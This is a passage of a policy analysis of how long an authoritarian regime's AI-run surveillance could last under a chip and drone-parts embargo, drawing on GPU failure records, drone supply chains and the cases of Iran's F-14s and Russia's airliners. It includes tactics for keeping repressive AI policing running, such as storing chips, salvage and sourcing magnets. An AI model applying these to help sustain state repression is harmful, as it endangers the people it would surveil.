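A domestic resistance could raise the threshold without an army. The example allows for 50,000 tokens a day per person, but a computer can write far more. If 100,000 people, or 1% of the population, each ran a small model at home that produced 58 tokens a second of believable chatter, each would add 5 million tokens a day, and together they would double the text the regime had to analyse. The regime could limit how much each account may send, ban powerful home computers or use small models to discard the obvious fakes,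 all of which cost less than matching a foreign military. Unarmed people who managed to hide a meeting would still face the drones when they gathered.

Foreign hackers are more dangerous because they can attack the control system itself. A defender with little computing power can search less of its own software for flaws and can't run its models for as long on each problem. A hostile army with better AI might also outmanoeuvre the regime's drones, however many it has. Against these threats, the computing power the regime needs depends on how much its enemy has, and 3,500 accelerators could be far too few.

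But the regime does not have to match an enemy's computing power. Nuclear weapons, difficult terrain or a powerful ally could deter an invasion, and an isolated control network would be harder to hack. With such protection, the minimum computing power the regime needs stays close to what it takes to hold down its own people. A supplier state could raise that minimum by credibly threatening to attack, because the regime would have to move accelerators from policing to defence. The supplier would then be using military pressure to make the embargo work, and would have to accept the risk of war.

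## How fast data-centre hardware fails without replacements

A regime that owns 10,000 accelerators and needs 3,500 of them, the working estimate for a state of 10 million people, can lose 6,500 and still have enough. If it can't buy replacements, the time it has left depends on the annual failure rate, the share of working devices that fail permanently in a year. Estimates of this rate range from under 1% to more than 20%, largely because they measure different things.

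### Physical life and economic life

A chip's physical life ends when it stops working and nobody can repair it. Its economic life usually ends earlier, when the owner could make more money by replacing it with a newer one. The common claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years mixes the two.

The claim that data-centre GPUs physically wear out within about three years rests largely on one remark. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes a person who claimed to be a principal AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The person said that GPUs in use 60% to 70% of the time would last one or two years, and three at most. Shilov could not verify the person's identity. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the quotation to an anonymous investor's post on Twitter. Goedecke thinks the investor got it from Tegus, a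 company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions. An insider paid that much has a reason to sound certain, and the remark included no count of failed chips.

The evidence for a short economic life is better. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* disputes the five or six years over which companies write off their chips. The rent for an H100 fell from over $8 an hour at its peak to about $2.10 in December 2025, and one index rates Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as roughly 25 times as efficient. An owner whose site has a fixed supply of electricity earns more by giving it to the newer chips. Epoch AI's median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last frontier model also measures competitiveness, since developers can move on from chips that still work. The figure ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years among the five recent designs it counted.

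Princeton CITP goes further and argues that H100 rents have fallen almost to running costs. That seems too strong for an owner with electricity to spare. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour it uses 7 cents of electricity an hour. Even with cooling and the rest of the server raising that several times over, the total would be far below the $2.10 rent. A regime would not be comparing rents anyway. At the same electricity price, ten thousand H100s would use about $6 million of electricity a year, which is little to spend on a system that keeps a ruler in power.

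Some cloud companies still run chips well past the supposed three-year limit. Goedecke cites statements from two of them. Google has said it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. These statements show that chips can last that long, but both companies have an interest in long lifespans, and neither said how many chips had failed. Amazon could have kept every server while replacing some of the GPUs inside.

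### What the failure records count

The most quoted figure, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Meta put 148 of them down to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory, which makes 220. Shilov scaled this up to a year:

220 ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

He then multiplied by three to get 27% over three years. The correct figure at a steady rate is about 24%, because a chip that has already failed can't be counted again. The larger problem is that the 220 events were interruptions, which don't always involve permanent chip failure. A memory error can stop a training run and disappear when someone resets the GPU. One bad chip can also cause several interruptions before anyone finds it.

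*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers. The whole job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, about 30% of them from GPU computing or memory faults. If each server held eight GPUs, the method that gave 9% for Llama 3 gives about 3% here. This figure isn't a clean measure of permanent loss either, because Meta had become quicker to remove misbehaving GPUs, which prevents interruptions whether or not the removed GPUs ever work again.

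Counting removed servers can also give a misleading failure rate, because operators take servers out of use for slow performance or as a precaution, as well as for confirmed faults, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If all of those failures had been permanent, IBM would have lost between a fifth and almost half of its hardware every year.

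Counts of replaced GPUs are closer to what a regime needs to know than counts of errors. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports both for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year | about 0.4% | about 0.8% |

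Delta's A100s averaged 13 critical errors per GPU per year, but staff replaced only one GPU for about every 3,700 errors. The error rate is therefore far higher than the rate of permanent failure.

With only six replacements, chance could have had a large effect. If H100s fail at random, two replacements in that period are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to about 3% a year. Delta also puts little strain on its chips. Liquid cooling keeps their average temperature at or below 40°C, and the A100s and H100s were busy only 51% and 41% of the time. Staff had tested the system heavily and replaced weak hardware before the count began. Errors were about ten times as frequent in that earlier period, so the table leaves out the chips most likely to fail early. The H100s also had more memory errors per chip than the A100s, and eight times a chip could not replace a faulty row of memory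 with a spare one. A longer study might therefore find a higher failure rate for the H100s.

Sellers' warranty payments offer a rough check on failure rates. Nvidia's claims rose from 0.17% of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026). The rise may reflect a real problem with newer products. But these figures are shares of revenue, and repairs also became more expensive that year, so they don't translate directly into a failure rate. Still, Nvidia's warranties last one to three years, and claims this low are hard to reconcile with nearly all chips failing within three years.

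The true rate of permanent loss is probably well below 9% for a well-run data centre with fairly new chips. A cautious planner might still use 9%, because a regime's chips could run hotter and longer than Delta's.

### Why large clusters seem to fail constantly

A large AI cluster can fail often even when its individual network links are fairly durable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. At that rate, 100,000 links would have 20,000 failures a year, or one every 26 minutes.

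Frequent failures waste a lot of time in training because the chips have to work in step. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs at Meta. If restarting took 10 of those minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. They divided the cluster into groups so that a failure stopped only one group.

A regime mostly needs inference, where this weakness matters much less. Each copy of a model runs on a few chips and does not depend on the other copies. When a chip fails, the copy that used it stops, and the remaining copies take over its work. A regime with 3,500 accelerators and a 9% annual failure rate would lose a chip about every 28 hours, which its technicians could handle during normal working days.

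### Titan's defective cards

The longest detailed record of GPUs wearing out comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each node. Oak Ridge installed it in late 2012 and retired it on 2 August 2019, according to *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* by Wang, Oral and colleagues.

Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the Titan supercomputer ran better than planned for more than two years, with one failure a week where the laboratory had expected one a day. Its GPUs began to fail more often in the second half of 2015. Uncorrectable memory errors stopped 58 jobs in all of 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. At the worst point, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, a rate of about 23% of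 its nodes a year.

Oak Ridge, Nvidia and Cray, the machine's builder, took until late 2016 to find the cause, a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU. The chip itself was sound, but technicians could not easily repair the card, so they had to replace the whole unit. By then Nvidia had stopped making the units.

Nvidia and the laboratory found or made enough replacement GPU cards for about half the machine. To choose which cards to replace, they used a model based on each card's age, position in the room and heat exposure. At the peak of the failures, the model predicted which cards would fail with over 90% accuracy. By July 2017 technicians had replaced 9,500 cards. The new cards then failed at a rate of about one a day, or 4% a year, while the 9,188 old ones failed at about five a day, or 20% a year.

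Large jobs kept crashing because the new cards were scattered through the machine and almost every large job included some old ones. A job on 4,000 nodes would run for an average of 57 hours between failures on new cards alone, but only 11 hours on old ones. The staff therefore changed the scheduling software to offer large jobs the nodes with new cards first, and to send small jobs and jobs that needed no GPU to the nodes with old ones. In simulations this gave large jobs a third more hours on reliable GPUs. The laboratory decided against a separate reserved queue because it might have left good nodes idle.

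A regime could sort its chips in the same way. It could run the models that direct drones on its most reliable accelerators and transcribe old recordings on the rest, where a crash would only delay the transcript. Sorting works without new chips, but it does not slow the failures.

To keep Titan running, Oak Ridge had the manufacturer's engineers, its failure model and thousands of cards made after normal production had ended. A regime under a cut-off would have none of these. Without replacements, a loss of 23% a year would have halved the number of working cards in Titan in about three years. The defect also took more than two years to appear, so a month of testing would not have revealed it. A regime could limit the danger by buying several types of accelerator from different production runs, but it would then need more kinds of spare parts.

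### The wear model

The time a regime has left can be estimated from three numbers: the devices it starts with (N₀), the smallest number it needs (R, the sufficiency threshold) and the failure rate (λ). If every working device has the same chance of failing at any moment, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

The curve flattens over time because fewer devices are left to fail. The regime reaches its threshold at time T, when N(T) = R. Solving for T gives

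T = ln(N₀ / R) / λ

For 10,000 accelerators and a threshold of 3,500, ln(N₀ / R) is about 1.05. The table uses rates from the failure records and ends with one pessimistic assumption.

| Failure rate | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10,000 fall to 3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | H100s replaced on Delta | 131 |
| 4% | Titan's new cards | 26 |
| 9% | GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run | 12 |
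| 20% | Titan's old cards | 5 |
| 25% | assumption | 4 |

Because λ is a continuous rate, a λ of 0.09 means that 8.6% of the chips fail in a full year, rather than 9%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. The 131-year figure is unrealistic because something else would destroy the chips long before then, so the other rows are more useful. Even at 25%, a regime with this reserve would have four years, which is longer than many coalitions of supplier states could count on staying together.

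A larger reserve adds less time than one might expect, because each doubling of the stock adds only ln(2) / λ years, or 7.7 years at 9%. A regime that went from 10,000 chips to 20,000 would extend its time from about 12 years to 19.

The threshold itself may also move. If the regime's need grows at a continuous rate h, it runs out when N₀ × e^(−λT) = R × e^(hT), so

T = ln(N₀ / R) / (λ + h)

With the failure rate λ at 0.09 and the growth rate h at 0.30, T falls from 12 years to about 2.7. At that growth rate, the regime needs 35% more computing power each year, which might happen if its opponents had steadily better AI. If the need tripled every year, h would be about 1.1 and the regime would have less than 11 months. The failure rate hardly matters at that speed, since chips that never failed would give the regime less than four more weeks.

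When h is negative, the need is falling, and if it falls faster than the chips fail, the regime never reaches its threshold. The threefold yearly gain in software efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues measured corresponds to an h of about −1.1, so the need would fall faster than chips fail at any rate in the table. Such gains could not continue for ever, but if they lasted three years and then stopped, the regime would need only about 130 accelerators. Its 10,000 chips would take 17 years to fall to that number even at a 25% failure rate. Wear alone therefore threatens a regime mainly when its task is growing.

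### How many spares a regime would need

Suppose the regime wants to keep all 10,000 accelerators running and replaces each one as it fails. The number of spares it needs is the number of devices, times the failure rate, times the years:

10,000 × 0.09 × 10 = 9,000 spares for ten years

A 4% failure rate would require 4,000 spares. If failures are independent, random variation adds little to a stock of this size, and about 200 extra spares would cover all but the unluckiest cases. An error in the estimated failure rate matters far more, because a true rate of 12% instead of 9% would require another 3,000 spares.

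But the regime does not have to run all 10,000. It could run the 3,500 it needs and keep the other 6,500 switched off. The working chips would then fail at a rate of 315 a year, and the reserve would last for

6,500 ÷ 315 ≈ 21 years

If the state ran all its chips from the start, it would have enough working chips for only 12 years, because the ones it did not need would wear out too. A ruler who expected an embargo would do better to keep the surplus in storage, provided that 3,500 working chips were enough for a crisis. The threefold allowance in the working estimate is meant to cover a crisis.

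This calculation assumes that chips do not fail in storage. Stored chips avoid heat and electrical load, but connectors can corrode and some components age even when unused. A stored card may also have a fault like Titan's that appears only after years of use. The regime could rotate cards through service to find such faults, but this would also wear them.

Delta's early errors also suggest that a regime should run every new chip under heavy load for a few weeks, while the supplier will still replace it, before storing the ones that pass. Weak parts tend to fail soon after installation.

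### Where a constant failure rate misleads

In the model, a ten-year-old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. Engineers usually expect failures to follow a "bathtub curve", in which the rate starts high, stays low for a long period and rises again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues found that the error rate on Delta dropped early and then showed no clear trend, but they watched for only two and a half years. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so nobody has ten years of records for it.

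Ageing could greatly shorten the regime's time. If the failure rate started at 4% and rose by two percentage points every year, the 10,000 chips would reach the threshold after about eight years instead of 26, with the rate then at 21%. A shared defect has a similar effect. If 1% of the chips failed each year for three years and failures then rose to Titan's rate of 23% a year, the regime would have a little over seven years in total.

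Differences in reliability between chips help the regime. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of failures in AI clusters, cites studies that found failures with systematic causes to be orders of magnitude more common than random ones. A systematic cause often affects particular machines, and once those are gone, the rest fail less often. Suppose half of the regime's chips fail at 4% a year and half at 20%, like Titan's two groups. If every chip failed at the initial average rate of 12%, the regime would have less than nine years. With the two groups it has about 12, because the weaker chips fail early and the average failure rate then falls.

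Some chips fail without stopping. *MCCL* describes hardware that keeps running at a lower speed, sometimes for hours, and is harder to find than hardware that stops completely. Worse, a chip can return wrong results without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues needed several days to find the cause in some cases, and wrote a tool that runs identical work on different servers and compares the results. A regime might not notice that a damaged accelerator was causing its system to misidentify faces. The regime could run the same comparison, but the duplicated work would use up computing power.

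Accelerators also depend on other hardware in the data centre. In the Llama 3 run, network switches and cables caused 35 interruptions, while power supplies and solid-state drives caused three each. In Meta's later run, solid-state drives caused 30. A growing number of those came from a fatal firmware bug that switched the drives to read-only mode. Meta could ask the manufacturer for a fix, but a regime cut off from updates could not do so directly.

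Measured failure rates for network parts are low. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month. That is about 0.7% a year, far below the 20% implied by the *MCCL* example, in which a link fails about once every five years. At Alibaba's rate, a regime with one link for each of 3,500 accelerators would have to fix about 24 links a year.

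Small losses still add up if nobody can replace the parts. Suppose 4% of accelerators fail each year and another 5% become useless because a power supply, drive or optical transceiver (which turns electrical signals into light) fails in their server. At the combined rate of 9%, the regime has 12 years instead of 26. These parts cost much less than accelerators and come from more manufacturers, so a regime that ran out of them would have planned badly. A broken cooling pump can stop hundreds of machines at once, and a cooling system that still runs but cools poorly will age all of them faster.

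### Cooler running, repair and salvage

Titan's records show how much heat affects GPU survival. Its GPUs sat in cages stacked one above another, with cold air entering from below. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of 19,319 GPU units from Titan, found that those in the top cage survived less well than those in the bottom one. Survival also varied widely within the bottom cage. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 90% of the best-placed GPUs there lasted six years, compared with just over 60% of those placed highest. At a constant rate, 90% survival over six years means a loss of 1.8% a year and 60% means 8.5%, so the same part could have several times the failure rate depending on its position within the cage.

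A regime could improve its cooling and lower the power limit on each chip. A lower limit reduces heat but also slows the chip, so the regime would need to use some of its reserve chips to do the same work. If these changes cut the failure rate from 9% to 4.5%, running all 10,000 chips together would keep the system going for about 23 years, slightly longer than the plan with 6,500 in storage. The halving is an assumption, and the benefit would shrink as chips failed and the rest had to work harder. Repeated heating and cooling can loosen the contact between a GPU and its board, so switching chips off every night might do more harm than leaving them on.

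Chinese companies repair Nvidia chips without the manufacturer's help. American export controls ban H100s and A100s from China, so Nvidia cannot legally service them there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) found about a dozen small firms doing the work. They repair fans and circuit boards, diagnose faulty memory and replace broken parts. One firm repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 for each GPU and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Nvidia's spokesperson called the use of restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but customers still pay for the repairs.

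Industry sources told the reporters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs a repair. That implies that 20% to 50% of chips break down each year, a much higher rate than on Delta, perhaps because many of these chips have run around the clock for years. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would need between 170 and 420 repairs a month, which is within the claimed capacity of the larger workshop. If technicians saved three-quarters of the broken chips, the regime would permanently lose 5% to 12.5% of its chips a year and would have between eight and 21 years. The three-quarters figure is an assumption because the firms gave no success rate, and they have an interest in making repairs sound routine.

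China has a huge electronics industry, with experienced technicians and plenty of components. A small energy exporter would find repairs much harder. Even ordinary operators often wait for outside help. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a platform running jobs on about 2,000 accelerators, found that how fast broken machines returned to work depended mainly on an external servicing company's schedule. A regime that relied on foreign technicians in peacetime would have to train its own before a cut-off.

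Salvage needs less skill than circuit-board repair. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs. If technicians discarded a server whenever one GPU died, a chip failure rate of 4% would remove about 32% of servers a year, and the regime would reach its threshold in just over three years. If technicians moved the seven good GPUs into other servers, it could last close to the full 26 years. Dead servers would also provide power supplies, fans, memory and cables. Salvage works best with many identical machines, but these are also the most exposed to a shared defect. It is probably harder with newer designs that combine processors and GPUs in a single module, as Delta's H100s do, because one failed component can put working ones out of service.

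## Drones, robots and their spare parts

Drones and robots wear out faster than servers because they move. A server stands in a cooled room, where heat and faulty components are the main dangers, while a patrol drone vibrates, lands hard, flies through rain and dust, and drains its battery several times a day. Opponents can also attack it. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a RUSI study of supply chains, describes small drones in Ukraine that hunt other drones with shotguns, nets and even sticks, weapons that a rioter on a rooftop could also use.

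### Batteries, motors and joints

The battery usually wears out first, because lithium batteries lose a little capacity with every charge. DJI rates the packs for its Matrice 350, a large drone for police and industrial work, at up to 400 charge cycles. A pack used for four flights a day would reach that limit in 100 days. Cold weather also shortens flights. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study based partly on a survey of 30 manufacturers, reports that soldiers lost missions in winter to sudden voltage drops. Batteries also age on the shelf, so a regime cannot store ten years' supply as it could with accelerators.

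A drone's electric motors have no brushes to wear down, so they tend to last until grit or hard landings ruin the bearings. Walking robots wear out sooner because every step loads the gears in their joints. Harmonic Drive, which makes compact gears for robot joints, gives its standard types a rated life of 7,000 to 10,000 hours under full load, by which time one in ten will have failed. If a robot has 20 such joints, the chance that at least one has failed by then is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The gears last considerably longer under lighter loads.

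Humanoid robots are too new to have long service records. Figure, an American maker, said in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours during an 11-month trial at a BMW factory, and that the forearm was a leading point of failure. That is only about 52 days of round-the-clock work, in a place where no one was trying to damage them.

War destroys drones long before they wear out. RUSI researchers estimated that in the first months of Russia's 2022 invasion, a Ukrainian quadcopter survived about three flights on average. Many of the drones in Ukraine are now first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target. Ukraine makes up to 200,000 of them a month, and its defence minister says it needs 400,000 unmanned systems a month to compete with Russia. Tollast writes that in 2025 the British Army received 3,000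 FPV drones and the US military ordered 10,000, which would last several days at Ukraine's rate of loss.

### Replacing a fleet of 10,000

Suppose a regime has 10,000 patrol drones, each making four flights a day. Assume that a fifth of them crash or wear out each year in routine policing, and that the whole fleet would last five days in a war like Ukraine's.

- Policing: 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 new drones a year
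- War: 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 new drones a day, or 730,000 a year

Losses from unrest would fall in between. If crowds brought down 1% of the fleet each day during a month of riots, the state would lose another 3,000 drones.

The policing fleet would also need 10,000 × 4 × 365 ÷ 400, or 36,500 batteries a year. If the regime had three packs for each drone when imports stopped, all of them would reach their rated life after 300 days, with about 85% of the drones still working. The packs would still work after that, but flights would get shorter. Flying each drone once a day would make the same packs last more than three years, but patrols would be much thinner.

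Who could supply the regime also depends on whether it is policing or fighting a war. Tollast puts the combined output of three leading American makers at about 48,000 drones a year in mid-2025. That is 24 times what the policing fleet needs, but less than 7% of what the war needs. A regime that only polices its own people could buy finished drones from many countries, while one fighting a war would need the backing of an industry on the scale of China's or Ukraine's.

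### Chinese parts in other countries' drones

A state that switches to another seller for its finished drones still depends on China, which supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their components, according to Tollast. The table combines figures from Tollast, the Snake Island Institute, CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* and S&P Global.

| Part | China's position | Other sources |
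|---|---|---|
| Motors | nearly all small drone motors until recently | new factories in Ukraine and Australia |
| Magnets for motors | over 80% of output, 91% to 98% of rare-earth refining | small plants in Europe, Japan and the United States |
| Batteries | most small high-power packs, over 70% of graphite anode material | cells from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan |
| Flight electronics | most cheap control boards and minor chips | European and Japanese processors and sensors |
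| Thermal cameras | about 90% of those sold in Ukraine | Ukrainian assembly, mostly with Chinese lenses and sensors |

Magnets are the hardest part to replace, because ferrite magnets, though cheaper, are far weaker for their weight than rare-earth ones. In 2024 the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone tried to build an FPV drone entirely from local parts. It got most of them locally, but still had to use Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics. Motor-G, a Ukrainian start-up that makes nearly 100,000 motors a month, also imports its magnets.

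A regime would need very few magnets, however. If the motors of one drone contain 60 grams of magnets, a fleet of 10,000 drones contains 600 kilograms. A single wind turbine can hold several hundred kilograms. S&P Global cites an estimate that drones worldwide used between 3,000 and 8,000 tonnes in 2025, so a supplier state would struggle to notice such a small diversion. The regime would still have to turn the magnets into motors. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that almost anyone can build one motor, but that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones at a reasonable cost.

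Some of Ukraine's other dependencies would matter less to a regime. Only China makes the AT7456E, a chip that displays speed and battery level on the pilot's video, but a drone that flies itself has no pilot to read them. Price would also be a smaller obstacle. Tollast's interviewees said some non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much. That would be ruinous for a country that uses millions of drones a year, but a ruler who buys 2,000 could afford it.

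### Skydio's batteries

In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, for selling drones to Taiwan. Skydio's chief executive, Bry, wrote in a letter to customers, *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, that the company's only customer there was the National Fire Agency. Skydio built its drones in the United States and had moved most of its component supply out of China, but all its batteries still came from a factory in Dongguan owned by a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK. Digitimes reports that China ordered the factory to stop supplying Skydio before the company had found another supplier. The factory's Japanese ownership did not protect Skydio's supply, because the factory was in China.

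Skydio had a substantial stock of batteries, but it rationed customers to one per new drone and did not expect another source until spring 2025. If a flight takes 30 minutes and a recharge takes 90, a drone with one battery can fly only a quarter of the time, while a drone with four can fly almost continuously. China had made new American drones much less useful within weeks by withholding one cheap part. Drones already in service had full sets of batteries and flew as before. Skydio survived, and in 2026 it was advertising more than 10,000 public-safety flights during the football World Cup.

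Supply from outside China has grown since then, though unevenly. Chinese goods made up almost 90% of Ukraine's drone component imports by value at the start of 2024 and about 38% in the first half of 2025, when most of the rest came from the European Union. The real Chinese share is probably higher, since European suppliers may use Chinese components themselves. All but one of the manufacturers in the Snake Island Institute's survey still bought something from China. CEPA notes that even drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese sensors, motors and circuit boards.

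American law will bar the Pentagon from buying Chinese battery materials from January 2028. Manufacturers need 18 to 24 months to qualify a new component, according to an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026), so many would have to start immediately. Replacing Chinese magnets will take longer. American plants could meet only about 10% of the country's magnet demand in 2025. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) expects new mines and refineries to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they open on schedule, and argues that each Chinese cut-off speeds this up by making rival projects profitable. But most of the new suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, so they would help a regime only if those governments let them sell to it.

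### Iran's F-14s

Nobody has yet cut off a country's entire police drone fleet from foreign parts, so the best evidence on how long machines last without them comes from crewed aircraft. In the 1970s the Shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States. Before the 1979 revolution, the United States delivered 79 of them and enough spare parts for ten years. Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) describes how Washington then imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. In 1980 Iraq invaded, and the new government needed the fighters after all.

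Estimates of how many F-14s Iran kept in service differ widely. American intelligence counted aircraft on satellite photographs for the CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft*, and The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* quotes a later CIA report with lower numbers. Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*, which draws on interviews with Iranian pilots, gives higher ones. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* and Trench Art's *Iran Worked Hard to Keep Its F-14s* give counts for later years.

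| Date | F-14s in working order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | about 30 of 76 | The Space Review, from the CIA |
| December 1983 | 14 to 20 | CIA |
| 1984 | 10 to 15 of 70 | The Space Review, from the CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1988 | 34 of 68, two with working radar | The National Interest |
| June 2025 | about 12 | Trench Art |
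| early 2026 | about 10 | Michigan Public |

The entry for 1988 suggests that sources disagree partly because an F-14 without its radar can still take off but lacks the ability that made it worth buying. They may also disagree because satellites cannot see into hardened shelters and pilots tend to think well of their own air force. By the CIA's counts, the working fleet fell by more than half in four years of war. About ten aircraft were still flying four decades later, because Iran used them sparingly and had dozens of others to strip for parts.

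Besides stripping aircraft, Iran used front companies and brokers to buy parts abroad. In 1985 American investigators arrested eight people over parts stolen from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Iranian engineers copied some components and adapted a ground-launched missile for the F-14. When the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had the aircraft shredded so that no parts could reach Iran.

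Smithsonian magazine blames the wartime decline on heavy flying and a lack of qualified mechanics, not on a shortage of spare parts. Many Iranian technicians had left with the Americans, and the new rulers jailed or murdered some of the others. But Farzin Nadimi, an analyst quoted by Michigan Public, says Iran used up its large stocks of parts very quickly. Both shortages probably mattered. After 1986, Iran could no longer use the fighter's main weapon, the Phoenix missile, because it lacked a small component, the special batteries inside the missile.

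The embargo helped weaken Iran against Iraq. By September 1984, the air force could no longer mount effective offensive operations, according to the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984). The government stayed in power, since it ruled through soldiers, police and militias and did not need F-14s to do so.

Israeli airstrikes appear to have destroyed what the embargo had left of Iran's F-14 fleet. Israel hit at least five of the jets in June 2025, according to The War Zone's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes*, and attacked their main base at Isfahan in March 2026. The Space Review counts at least eight wrecks there on satellite images, while The War Zone counts two or three. The aviation historian Tom Cooper thinks some of the targets were wooden decoys. In April a US Senate committee approved a bill to restore one retired American F-14 to flying condition. In *US 'Maverick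 Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, Jennings takes this as a sign that Iran has none left.

### Russia's airliners

Russia lost far more aircraft support at once after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments banned exports of aircraft, parts, maintenance and technical documents to Russia, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supporting its airlines. Russia had 817 foreign-made airliners that April. Observers expected the fleet to stop flying within months, according to BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*.

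Russian airlines kept flying after the ban on Western parts. By official figures, they carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 112 million in 2024. Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper Izvestia that traffic fell in 2025 as the fleet shrank. By mid-2026, 19.3% of the 673 aircraft at the eleven largest airlines were out of service because they lacked Western parts, tools or instruments, CargoForwarder Global's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) reports. If those losses had built up steadily since the ban, the rate would be about 5% a year. This rate is only roughly comparable to the failure rates of chips, because grounded aircraft can return to service and airlines may already have dropped others from their fleets.

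The average covers big differences between types of aircraft. In February 2026 fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 Western long-haul jets were working, according to United24 Media's *Russian Airlines Face Mounting Risk After Five Engine Breakdowns*. In 2022 the transport ministry had predicted that this fleet would shrink to 52 by 2030. S7, a large private airline, had grounded 32% of its 104 jets. Many of these were newer Airbuses with Pratt & Whitney engines from a family with a manufacturing defect, which also grounded hundreds of aircraft elsewhere. Unlike airlines elsewhere, S7 could not send its engines to authorised workshops. As with Titan's faulty cards, the defect did much more harm to an owner without the maker's help.

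Russian airlines were stripping stored aircraft for parts by July 2022, according to Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) estimates that this had involved 25% to 30% of the fleet by the following year. Parts also came through third countries, and smugglers brought some directly from the United States and Europe. Iranian workshops now repair Russian landing gear, but attempts to have engines repaired there have failed. Airlines also brought old aircraft back into use, and Aeroflot leased another Airbus with a crew to cover for its grounded ones.

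This made flying less safe. Incidents doubled in 2023 although there were fewer flights. From January to late November 2025, Russian airlines had more than 800 equipment failures that led to a cancellation or emergency landing, compared with just over 200 in the same period of 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The figures come from a channel that monitors incidents, so better reporting may explain part of the rise.

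Cutting off spare parts reduced the number of working aircraft in Iran and Russia over years, but never to zero. Quality fell sooner than numbers did, as Iran's fighters lost their radars and Russia's airliners became less reliable. A supplier state that only counted the aircraft still flying would underestimate the damage done by its embargo. It would be just as wrong to expect a collapse on a particular date. Odessa Journal cites a prediction that Russia's fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, but most of it was still flying that summer.

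### Are drones like aircraft?

A small drone needs only a screwdriver, a soldering iron and parts that hobby shops sell, while an airliner needs certified parts, detailed manuals and many skilled mechanics. Ukraine's workshops swap motors, cameras and radios between designs, and build battery packs from the same Samsung cells that other industries use. A regime could do the same, so a ban on drone parts should be easier to evade than a ban on jet engines.

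Iran's experience with its other aircraft supports this. Only Iran and the United States ever flew the F-14, and the United States was enforcing the embargo. Many air forces flew the older F-4 and F-5, and StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2006) explains that Iran could usually find someone with parts to sell. Its airline kept Boeing 747s and 707s flying through ordinary commercial purchases, according to an analyst quoted in The Press (1984). The more owners a machine has around the world, the less leverage its parts provide, and popular small drones have far more owners than any fighter.

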